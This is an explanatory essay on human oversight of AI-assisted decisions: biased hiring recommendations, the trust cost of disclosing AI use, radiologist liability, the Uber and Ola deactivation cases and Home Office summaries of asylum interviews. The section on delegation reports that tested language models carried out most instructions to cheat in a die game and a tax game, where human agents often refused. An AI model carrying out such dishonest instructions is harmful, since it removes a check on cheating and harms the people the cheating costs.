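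Participants did this four times, first without advice and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased, in random order. The researchers simulated the AI. They based the moderate bias on how strongly three real language models had favoured white candidates when ranking CVs, and also tested an equally strong bias in the opposite direction. With severe bias, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

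The jobs were either well paid, such as nurse practitioner, or low paid, such as housekeeper. The table shows the share of the AI's recommendations that favoured white candidates and the estimated probability that a participant chose both white men.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: AI | Well-paid jobs: participants | Low-paid jobs: AI | Low-paid jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% | | 41% |
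| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias for non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI was moderately biased, the participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When it was severely biased, they resisted somewhat, but 85% to 91% of their choices still followed the AI's advice. The researchers also compared choices made with biased advice to choices made with neutral advice or none. Three of the sixteen differences were not statistically significant, all of them at moderate bias, so the moderate results are less certain than the severe ones.

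This is a problem for an employer that relies on human review to catch discrimination, but it isn't quite automation bias. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the recommendation without ignoring evidence in the CVs or choosing a worse candidate. People might defer in the same way to a colleague's tip about two equal candidates, but the experiment had no human adviser for comparison.

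Participants could hardly have recognised the bias from what they saw, either. Four candidates make six possible pairs, so a fair tool that picked a pair at random would recommend two white men one time in six. A single all-white recommendation is therefore weak evidence of bias. The chance of a fair tool making ten in a row is about one in sixty million, but each participant saw only one severely biased shortlist. A manager who fills two posts a year is not much more able to spot the pattern. Someone at the employer would have to count recommendations across many jobs, which is a different task from reviewing each one.

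Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified CV to match the pace of real screening. The experiment was less realistic in other ways, since ChatGPT wrote the work histories and all the candidates were men. The researchers discarded 345 of the 2,300 shortlists because the participant had picked the unqualified man, and several hundred more after they found an error in some of the recommendations. Few participants were professional recruiters. Participants with more hiring experience did no better, which is weak evidence that professionals wouldn't either.

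### What made people resist the advice

The University of Washington reported that bias dropped 13% when participants began with an implicit association test. In this test, people sort words and pictures by race and social status, and their reaction times indicate which ones they associate. Employers already use such tests in training on unconscious bias, so this step would be easy to adopt if the result holds.

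The evidence for the 13% difference is weak. Participants took the test before shortlisting in half of the conditions and afterwards in the other half. The order mattered in the overall analysis, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and Wilson and colleagues describe the difference as a trend. It came mainly from participants choosing more Black and Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs. For Asian candidates, it came from participants choosing fewer of them for low-paid jobs. The order also had no detectably larger effect when the advice was biased, so the test may have made people think about stereotypes without making them more sceptical of the AI. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices.

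Scepticism alone protected participants against one kind of bias much better than another. Among those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, decisions shifted by about 4 percentage points when severe bias matched the familiar stereotype of white men in well-paid jobs and other men in low-paid ones. When the bias ran the other way, their decisions shifted by about 49 points. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people noticed and resisted the bias only when it was one they already knew about.

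There is some evidence that people correct biased advice once they notice it. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in which 260 participants received recommendations that favoured German or Turkish candidates. Those who noticed the bias relied on the recommendations less. Wilson and colleagues also say that earlier research is inconsistent about whether people amplify or reduce an AI system's bias. As they say, their own results don't support getting rid of human reviewers, but the results do suggest that a reviewer who sees one case at a time is bad at detecting patterns.

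### The cost of admitting that AI helped

At the furniture company, nobody told the clerk that an AI assistant had summarised the complaint against her. Experiments on trust suggest a motive for not disclosing this kind of AI use.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers disclosed AI use. Participants who often used AI reacted similarly. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, for instance by adding that a human had reviewed the AI's output. An employer may therefore not reassure a rejected applicant by saying the same.

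Schilke and Reimann then studied personnel decisions more closely in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while others saw only a spinning "loading" symbol. The disclosure lowered the director's average trust score from 2.81 to 2.38. Participants who knew about ChatGPT also thought him less committed to his job and less authentic. The experiment was small, but a repeat found the same pattern.

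In a companion study, 130 people imagined that an acquaintance who works as a human resource manager told them she was shortlisting candidates with ChatGPT. Of these, 76 thought it socially inappropriate, and the researchers asked them why. Some said she was taking the easy route. One wrote that "moral legitimacy requires clarity about accountability". (ChatGPT also did the first scoring of these answers, a fact that the researchers disclose.)

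Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar "AI penalty" in a separate experiment with 547 people. The penalty applied whether AI had written the whole message or only helped with it.

In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less, research finds* (2025), an article on the University of Arizona's site, Schilke and Reimann write that trust fell most when others discovered someone's quiet use of AI, more than when the person disclosed it. They suggest that being upfront may therefore be the better policy.

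Whether a manager loses less trust by admitting AI use or by staying silent depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting it lowers trust in her by 15 points and exposure lowers it by 30. If *p* is the probability of exposure, she loses 30 × *p* points on average by staying silent, which is less than 15 whenever *p* is below one half. In most offices *p* is probably far below that. The clerk cannot see the personnel officer's screen or the search log, so she has almost no way to find out.

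The loss of trust may be rational, since someone who learns that ChatGPT drafted a dismissal letter has learned something about how much effort the director put into it. But a director who uses ChatGPT and keeps quiet about it avoids the loss of trust that comes with admitting it. Schilke and Reimann warn that a duty to disclose needs firm enforcement, or it will mainly punish the people who comply. They mention AI detectors as one means of enforcement. An employer could more simply have its own assistant automatically mark the AI-written passages on every form, so that no employee has to decide whether to disclose them.

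In all of these experiments, participants imagined encounters with people they barely knew. A manager whose staff have trusted her for ten years might lose less trust, and the penalty for using AI may shrink as its use becomes ordinary.

### Cheating through a machine

Human review also relies on the people in charge wanting a fair result. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether people behave less honestly when a machine acts for them.

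In the basic task, participants reported ten private die rolls and earned one US cent per point reported. An honest participant would earn about 35 cents, and one who reported a six every time would earn 60. In the first experiment, with 597 people, one group reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them and gave it instructions in one of three ways. Some wrote an explicit rule stating which number to report for each possible roll. Some chose a set of honest, partly dishonest or completely dishonest example reports to train the machine on. The rest turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

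About 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest, compared with about 75% of those who delegated using explicit rules, 50% using training examples and 15% using the dial. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by the moral discomfort of cheating. Someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to recognize that she is lying, while someone who turns a dial toward profit gets the same money without specifying how. But ignorance was a weak excuse, at least for people who chose training examples, because a separate group could usually predict what a machine trained on each set would do. By Thompson's standard for excusing ignorance, most of the people who chose the examples would remain responsible.

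Configuring a personnel system can work like setting the dial in the experiments. A head of personnel who would never write "reject anyone who has taken long sick leave" might select "prioritise predicted attendance". This extrapolates from experiments about lying for a few cents, and a real head of personnel might not see the connection. Still, it's a reason to ask who chose a tool's goals as well as who signed the result.

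In later experiments, participants gave written instructions to a human or a language model. When the task was reporting die rolls, they did not ask the model to cheat more than they asked the human to. In a tax game, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross, they told models to declare slightly less of their income than they told humans to declare, on average 83% compared with 85%.

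Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. The four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and 60% in the tax game. Adding a sentence to the user's instructions that prohibited the specific form of cheating reduced the models' compliance most, while general reminders about fairness did less. The percentages should not be applied to the assistants that offices use now, because newer models have overtaken the four tested, which were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

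The human refusals matter regardless of what today's models do. When a manager asks a junior colleague to write up only the bad parts of someone's file, the colleague may object. If an AI assistant does the writing instead, the organisation loses that chance of an objection, and a reviewer at the end would have to notice that the write-up left out the rest of the file, which the colleague would have known from the start.

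### Blame for overruling the AI

A reviewer also has to think about what will happen to her if she overrules the AI and is wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a mock-jury study led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two hypothetical malpractice suits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what it had found, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates.

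In the brain case, the radiologist missed the same bleed in every version. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

Some of this severity is reasonable, since a flag from the AI is a reason to look harder. But jurors hear only about flags that turned out to be right. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI system flags 19 of those 20 but also 49 (5%) of the 980 healthy scans. Only 19 of its 68 flags, or 28%, are then correct. A radiologist who works with this system has to overrule it often to do her job well, but when she is wrong to do so, the flag will look to jurors like a warning she ignored.

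Written records make that easier to prove. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images. In a European Society of Radiology survey it cites, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for an AI system's bad outcome, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. A record can also help the person harmed, as the assistant's half-page could help the furniture company's clerk.

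Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that American experiments suggest lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. This gives doctors a legal reason to follow the advice, although people tend to assume that fear of lawsuits makes doctors avoid it. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists therefore have an incentive not to disagree with the AI, which leads to anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests for patients. The radiologist's position is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, except that the radiologist can avoid blame by agreeing with the AI.

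Information about error rates helped the radiologist's defense. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did if they knew how often the AI's all-clears are wrong. A reviewer needs these figures to defend herself this way, but the provider usually has them. A recruiter who overruled one of Workday's ratings could not cite the company's bias tests, because Workday's lawyers have kept the results privileged.

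Like the hiring study, the jury study used ordinary people and invented cases. Most real malpractice suits settle before a jury hears them, although lawyers presumably consider what a jury would do when they settle. In many countries, court-appointed experts influence the outcome more than laypeople do.

### What effective review requires

In March 2026, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues followed up with an experiment on when the radiologist reads the scan. They reused the brain case with 282 mock jurors, and the radiologist always rejected the AI's flag. In one version, she read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the flag. Nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty of care when she read it once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

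This is evidence about blame, not accuracy, because the radiologist in the story missed the bleed both times and the extra reading did nothing for the patient. Wilson and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that judging first also improves decisions, because their participants treated the racial groups about equally before seeing any advice. But nobody in that study committed to a choice and then received the AI's recommendation, so it doesn't show how many would have kept their first choice.

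Judging first also lets an employer measure the AI's influence. If a recruiter writes her own shortlist before seeing the AI's and records any changes, the employer can count how often she moved toward the AI's choices and see which applicants lost out. Wilson and colleagues cite a company that reported saving more than £1 million and cutting hiring time by 90% with AI screening, but much of that saving would disappear if staff read every application first. An employer could instead ask recruiters to judge first on a random sample, say one vacancy in twenty.

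Reading first is only useful if the reviewer has something independent to read. The furniture company's manager could not have learned from his form that the customer swore at the clerk, because that fact was in the email. A reviewer needs the source documents, and for some faults she also needs totals, because no single CV contains evidence that a tool favours white applicants.

None of these experiments varied the time available, so they don't show how many minutes are enough. But some arrangements clearly allow too little. If a complaint takes three minutes to read and a department receives two hundred a week, reading alone takes ten hours a week. An employer that adds this review to a full-time job without removing other work has not provided the time for it.

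The formal right to overrule the AI isn't enough either if exercising that right is risky. Many organisations would ask a reviewer to justify any departure from the recommendation in writing. Disagreeing then takes more effort than agreeing, and the mock jurors also attached blame to it. It would be fairer to ask for a short reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees, and to check some of the decisions in which she agreed. She should also know the tool's error rates before she has to defend a decision.

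Providers often offer explanations of the AI's output as a remedy for overreliance. According to Wilson and colleagues' survey of the research, explanations sometimes reduce overreliance, depending on their type, and seem to help more when the task is hard. Overreliance is less common when the task is easy, which suggests making the reviewer's task easier, for example by showing her the customer's email beside the summary and marking the passages the summary left out.

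An employer can also test whether its reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose an audit estimates that a screening tool wrongly rejects 50 of every 1,000 applicants. If reviewers reverse only ten rejections, they have missed at least 40 mistakes, however carefully each reviewer signed off. Where no such estimate exists, the employer could plant errors by having its tool recommend an unqualified candidate and checking which reviewers notice. Wilson and colleagues included an unqualified candidate, but their AI never recommended that person. Staff should know that such tests take place, and the planted applicant should be fictional and added to the real pool, so that no real applicant loses an interview.

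## Dismissals at Uber and Ola, and managers who use AI to judge staff

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide how much human reviewers must do before a decision counts as theirs rather than the software's. Uber and Ola run apps that match passengers with drivers, and both use software to look for fraud. When Uber concludes that a driver has cheated, it deactivates the driver's account, which ends their work for the company. In one of the three linked cases before the court, four drivers had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. In the other two, drivers wanted to know how Uber and Ola used their data to assign rides, set pay and score them.

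Most of these drivers worked in the UK, where the Supreme Court had ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers are "workers". That status brings a minimum wage and paid holidays but no right to claim unfair dismissal. The drivers therefore relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, and Article 15 entitles people to information about the logic of such decisions. A company could avoid both rules by having an employee click "approve". To prevent this, European guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, as Metikoš notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time", 2023).

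### From a fraud signal to a closed account

*Uber judgment*, an account of the deactivation case by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes the process as Uber presented it. Software called ERAF checked drivers' behaviour against dozens of rules and flagged possible fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information. Both had to agree, according to *March 2021*, WageIndicator's summary of the lower court's ruling.

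Uber later explained the rule that had flagged one of the drivers. Drivers receive a fee for some cancelled rides. The rule was based on how many of these fees he had collected in a given period, how many rides he had completed, and the ratio between the two.

Suppose a driver completes 60 rides in a week and collects fees on another 40. He may have accepted rides and then stalled until the passengers gave up, or he may have spent the week outside a stadium where passengers couldn't find his car. The counts would be the same either way. To tell which happened, reviewers would need the driver's messages and location records, or they could ask him.

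Uber told all four drivers that its decision was final. Only one, driver 3 in the court's numbering, received a message describing what he was accused of doing. Uber told the other three that they had committed fraud but not what kind.

### Why two reviewers were not enough

The lower court accepted Uber's account in 2021. An Uber spokesperson said at the time that the court had confirmed "meaningful human involvement", according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. The appeal court overturned that finding for drivers 1, 2 and 4 because Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

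Uber described its protocols but did not explain how the reviewers had influenced these three decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber also gave no examples or numbers of cases in which its team spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close his account. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) adds that, according to the judgment, Uber's own privacy statement described the deactivation of fraudulent users as an automated decision, and the risk team worked in Kraków, Poland. The team's location seems a weak point against Uber, since someone in Kraków can phone a driver in London.

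Driver 3 lost on this issue. Uber said it had interviewed him in person before deactivating his account, he did not dispute this, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened. An interview gives the reviewer information that the software didn't have, unlike a second employee's review of the same flag. It can still be a formality, and the court did not have to find that this one changed anyone's mind.

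Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed. The ruling doesn't establish that the three drivers were honest, or that nobody in Kraków read their files. The missing evidence counted against Uber, which could have supplied it, whereas in the Workday lawsuit the applicants are struggling to obtain the records they need to prove their case.

Uber ran the fraud software, employed the reviewers and sent the messages, so there was no outside provider to blame or whose secrets it had to protect. The decision was still split between people who wrote rules and people who applied them, and Uber never explained to the court how the work of the two groups led to the decision.

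### What the companies had to explain

The court also treated assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores" as automated decisions, according to a news report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Ola had to disclose information about its fraud score, the "earning profile" it kept on each driver, and how it allocated journeys. It also had to supply data in a format that a computer can process, which according to WageIndicator ruled out PDF files.

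An explanation had to list the factors behind a decision and, in aggregate, how much weight each carried. It also had to be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons. Both companies argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help drivers evade fraud checks. The second worry is reasonable, because if a driver knows that the software flags him at 40 cancellations, he can stop at 39. But the court did not order the companies to publish such thresholds. Metikoš explains that it rejected their argument because they had withheld everything, when a partial explanation could have protected their secrets.

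Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, presents the rulings as a rejection of Uber's "humans in the loop" defence. Metikoš calls them only a partial victory, because the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions that are *solely* automated. He finds the court's reading unconvincing but understandable, since the legal article is so badly drafted. In 2020, the Austrian data protection authority had read the article more broadly and granted a request even though the decision was not fully automated.

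On the Amsterdam court's reading, driver 3's interview defeated his claim that software had dismissed him, and therefore also his claim to be told how the software worked. Yet he was presumably interviewed because the software had flagged him. A company that adds a real human reviewer improves its decisions, but it may also escape the duty to explain the part of the process that the reviewer can't explain. The delivery clerk whose manager signed a warning based on an AI summary would be in the same position.

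Uber did not fully comply even with the narrower duty. In October 2023 a district court judge found that it had failed to give two of the drivers the required information. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, says Uber had supplied only more details of the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic. Uber again argued that the decisions were not automated. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business model. The penalties had reached €584,000, equivalent to 146 days at €4,000 a day, and were still rising.

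For the driver with the cancellation fees, the judge accepted Uber's explanation as clear and, for now, sufficient. The explanation was mostly the three quantities in the rule and a statement that his share of paid cancellations was disproportionate. If that was enough, Uber could probably have explained the other two cases without revealing much to fraudsters.

### Blocked first and reviewed later

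The four drivers in Amsterdam had some human reviewers, even if those reviewers did little. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that it had deactivated drivers between 2018 and 2022 with no human involvement. The case began with a complaint to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of 171 French drivers. CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026) says the finding covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings.

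Uber is appealing the fine. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent deactivations. It also argues that the fine is disproportionate because low ratings led to only 126 deactivations in Europe in 2021. That number leaves out other years and temporary suspensions, so it isn't enough to judge whether the fine is too high. Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation*, report that Uber has since stopped the practice. They put its 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, which makes the fine about 1.9% of turnover, a little under half the legal maximum.

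The timing of the review matters as much as its quality. If software blocks an account on Monday and a careful reviewer restores it on Friday, the driver has still lost most of a week's income. Uber's position is understandable, since banks also block cards automatically when they suspect fraud, and most customers are glad of it. But a bank's customer can usually pay another way, while a driver may have no other income. Uber could instead hold back the disputed fees and leave the account open until someone has looked at the case.

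Software can also reduce a driver's income without closing his account. In a collective action against Uber, the Dutch foundation WIE International argues that the company's automated fare-setting and ride allocation also break Article 22. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, cites a preliminary estimate by Oxera, a consultancy the foundation hired. Of the Dutch drivers in Oxera's data, 48% earned less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. In the UK data, 66.7% earned less, with an average loss of £5,337. These are a claimant's figures, and they also show that about half of the Dutch drivers didn't lose income. If the allegation is right, though, human review of dismissals leaves out most of the decisions that affect what drivers earn.

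### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses several of these problems. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Only a human may restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, which rules out automatic temporary blocks as well as automatic dismissals. The platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks.

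The duty to explain covers decisions that software supports as well as those it makes. Driver 3 would therefore be entitled to reasons even though he had an interview, and a platform could no longer escape the duty by adding a reviewer. The directive also protects reviewers from dismissal or discipline for overriding the software. Mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who overruled a correct AI warning, so reviewers may well need this protection.

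The law firm Linklaters notes that member states must also introduce a rebuttable presumption of employment. Where the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law will treat that person as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Deactivation would then be a dismissal, which employers in most member states have to justify, so drivers would no longer have to rely on data protection law to challenge it.

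The directive's effect depends largely on national laws. A directive binds governments, and a driver generally can't enforce it against a private company until his country has passed a law to implement it. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but that is slow. James Farrar, the general secretary of the drivers' union, predicted in 2023 that the directive would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments got serious about enforcement. The requirement that a human take the decision could also lead to another symbolic review, since Uber said that two humans had taken its decisions.

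The directive won't help most of the drivers who won in Amsterdam, because it covers work done in the EU and they worked in Britain. It also doesn't cover staff in shops, offices or warehouses who don't work through a platform.

### AI tools in ordinary workplaces

Software does some managerial work in many of those places too. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about "algorithmic management", which is software that wholly or partly automates tasks managers used to do. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, the resulting working paper, finds that such tools are already common in most of the six countries. Managers said the tools often improve their decisions and make their own jobs more satisfying. But they also had concerns, including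 unclear accountability, tools whose logic they could not easily follow, and inadequate protection of workers' health.

The complaint about accountability is striking because it comes from people who use the tools and might be expected to defend them. Their view that decisions have improved is weaker evidence, since the survey did not ask the workers. The OECD's definition is also broad enough to include software without AI. The survey may count a firm that uses a program to draw up shifts, but it could easily miss a manager who privately asks a chatbot about an employee.

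### A dismissal letter written with a chat assistant

In another invented case, a letting agent refuses three times to show flats alone in the evening. Her manager pastes eleven of her messages into a chat assistant and asks whether this is insubordination. He leaves out a twelfth, in which she told him a man had followed her to her car after a viewing. The assistant answers that it could be, but that he should first ask why she refused. Instead, he asks the assistant for "a firm dismissal letter".

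The letter gives three reasons. The refusals were his own complaint, and the assistant added the other two, damage to the team's morale and a loss of trust. He agrees with both when he reads them, signs the letter and deletes the chat.

The manager chose the evidence here, and the assistant could not have known about the twelfth message. If the assistant had searched the company's mailbox itself, as the furniture company's assistant did, the manager's question and the search settings would together have determined the evidence. His responsibility is clearer when he chooses the evidence himself, but an outsider who has only the letter can't tell which happened.

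It is harder to say whose reasoning the letter contains. Managers have long signed letters that a personnel officer or solicitor drafted, and nobody thinks this makes the reasons someone else's. A drafted reason becomes the manager's own if he believes it and can defend it. If asked how the agent had damaged morale, this manager might have no example. The reason would then be in the letter only because dismissal letters often include one like it.

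That matters when an English employment tribunal hears an unfair dismissal claim. Under a test from a 1978 case, *British Home Stores v Burchell*, the tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed that the employee had misbehaved, had reasonable grounds for the belief, and had investigated reasonably. It does not usually decide for itself whether she misbehaved. These questions concern what the manager knew and thought at the time, some of which the chat records.

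| What the tribunal might ask | What the letter shows | What the chat would show |
|---|---|---|
| What did he look at? | Three refusals | The eleven messages he pasted in, which her lawyer could compare with the mailbox |
| Did he consider her side? | Nothing | The assistant told him to ask her, and he asked for a letter instead |
| Which reasons did he have before the letter was drafted? | Three, over his signature | One |

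English law can deal with a person who misleads the decision-maker. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a line manager invented a record of poor performance for an employee who had reported suspected wrongdoing, and a second manager, who knew nothing of this, dismissed her for poor performance. The UK Supreme Court held that the real reason for the dismissal was the one the line manager had hidden. That reasoning applies only when someone has hidden a reason. If a search setting or a summary leaves out a message that would help the employee, nobody has hidden anything, and she would probably have to argue that the investigation was inadequate, which requires knowing what the assistant left out.

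### When the chat is deleted

Without the chat, the tribunal has only the letter and the manager's memory. He may honestly remember having three reasons all along, because he has since read the letter several times. Asking the assistant the same questions again will not recover its original answers, since a language model can answer differently each time and the provider may have replaced the model.

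The agent may have a right to a copy of the chat while it exists. Messages about an identifiable employee are normally her personal data, and the GDPR and its UK equivalent let her request them. This right doesn't depend on whether the decision was automated, so the limit that the Amsterdam court placed on explanations doesn't apply. In the UK it is a crime to delete personal data to keep it from someone who has requested it and is entitled to it. But a manager who deletes the chat before she asks doesn't commit that offence, and she is unlikely to ask if nobody has told her that he used an assistant.

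It also matters whose account he used. If it was the company's, the IT department may be able to recover the conversation or at least show that it took place. If he used a private account on his own phone, the company can say it never held the chat, much as Workday said it did not control its customers' data. A tribunal can draw an unfavourable conclusion from missing documents when it finds the explanation for their absence unconvincing, but only if somebody knows the documents existed.

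Once an assistant has received eleven of the employee's messages and drafted the dismissal letter, the chat is closer to an investigation file than to a private conversation. Managers have always talked difficult cases over with a colleague or a spouse, and no tribunal expects a transcript, but a spouse doesn't usually read the messages and draft the letter. There is still a fair objection to putting every question to a chatbot in the employee's file, because managers might stop asking, including those who would have received good advice, as this manager did.

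An employer could let managers keep general questions about procedure private, but ask them to save the prompts, pasted documents and answers whenever they ask about a named employee. That record would sometimes help the employer. If a manager had pasted in all twelve messages, asked for the case on both sides and then met the agent before deciding, the manager would have better evidence of a careful review than Uber could produce for its team in Kraków.

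## AI summaries of asylum interviews and complaints

Since April 2026, the Home Office, the British interior ministry, has routinely used a language model to summarise the transcripts of asylum interviews for the officials who grant or refuse protection. As ministers point out, the summary does not formally decide the claim, but it can change the result because it shapes the official's first impression.

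### From the interview to the decision

A person who claims asylum in the UK has a screening interview and later a longer one, in which she explains why she fears returning home. The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson describe the process in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group. The transcript of the longer interview can run to 50 pages or more, and the applicant or her lawyer can have a copy. A caseworker, who may never have met her, then decides the claim in writing. If he refuses it, she can normally appeal to a tribunal.

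The caseworker first considers whether the applicant probably has a characteristic, such as a religion or political opinion, that could cause her to fear persecution, and whether she really does fear it. He then considers whether there is a reasonable likelihood that she would be persecuted if she went back. The law requires him to take into account everything material from her testimony and from information about her country.

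The Home Office has two AI tools for asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the interview transcript. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising the department's notes on conditions in each country. Those notes are already summaries, as Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out, so the search tool produces summaries of summaries.

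According to the same paper, the Home Office developed the tools with a contractor, Methods Analytics. The underlying model comes from OpenAI and runs on Microsoft's Azure platform, and the data is stored in Amazon's cloud. The paper names the model as GPT-4, while *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) names GPT-4o, a later version from 2024. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) notes that no published government document names the model. When Open Rights Group asked what data the model was trained on, the Home Office replied that this was proprietary information belonging to the organisations that created the model.

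In an invented case, an Iranian woman says in her asylum interview that police arrested her in Farvardin, a month of the Iranian calendar that runs from about 21 March to 20 April. The interpreter translates this as "March" at question 40 and as "April" at question 112. At question 113 she explains that both answers refer to the same month. The AI summary of the interview states that she gave two different dates for her arrest.

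That sentence is accurate, but it gives the caseworker a reason to doubt her before he opens the transcript. If he reads carefully, he will reach question 113 and the summary will do no harm. If he skims, or reads mainly to find other inconsistencies, he may refuse the claim over a point she has already answered. She would receive his reasons and could get the transcript, but she would not see the summary that started his doubts. As at the furniture company, the decision-maker would have received a true fact without its explanation.

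### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office tested the interview tool in two eight-week phases in 2024. The larger phase gave summaries to 60 caseworkers. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers with summaries reviewed each transcript 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group. That implies about 72 minutes per transcript without the tool and 49 with it.

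Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. In a survey after the first phase, 23% of the caseworkers who used the remaining summaries said they were not fully confident in them. Only 26 people answered, so 23% is probably six people. The Home Office left out the second survey because only six people replied to it.

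The policy search tool reportedly saved 37 minutes per case. Users said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries, and 5% of surveyed users were not confident in its accuracy. Allen, Masters and Jackson object that confidence is a poor substitute for measured accuracy. They are right, because a caseworker who has not checked an answer may be confident in a wrong one.

To see whether the summaries affected decisions, reviewers assessed a sample from each group using the department's usual quality checks. They upheld a similar share of decisions in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had made decisions neither better nor worse. It did not publish the sample size. More seriously, the specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so the comparison suggests that caseworkers can decide well with summaries an expert has approved, but it can't show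 what they do with faulty ones.

The Home Office could use closed cases to test whether summaries influence decisions, without putting any applicant at risk. It could give one group of caseworkers the transcript alone and another group the same transcript with a summary that specialists had rejected, then compare their decisions. Instead, the department asked caseworkers about overreliance, and none of those interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced them or could influence them. They may be right, but people can't easily tell what they would have decided without a document they have already read. Participants in the hiring experiments closely followed biased recommendations, including many who said they gave the recommendations little importance.

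The tool's summaries don't show which part of the transcript each statement comes from, which makes mistakes harder to catch. The designers left this out to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubts one sentence may have to search 50 pages, and some caseworkers said they saved little time for this reason. Only 42% of those surveyed thought the summary contained the right amount of information.

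Allen, Masters and Jackson suggest an index, which might list paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 as describing torture. Like a summary, an index can miss a passage, but it directs the caseworker to the applicant's own words, where he can see her explanation as well as the apparent contradiction.

The barristers also question how the tool saves time. They find it hard to see how caseworkers could save any if they must check the summary against the whole transcript, so they suspect that many will rely on the summary instead. But caseworkers may save time and still read everything, because the Home Office designed the tool partly to refresh their memories, and someone who knows the outline of a claim may read the full transcript faster and reread less of it. The pilot results don't show whether caseworkers read faster or read less, because caseworkers logged their own cases and nobody reported how much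 of each transcript they had read.

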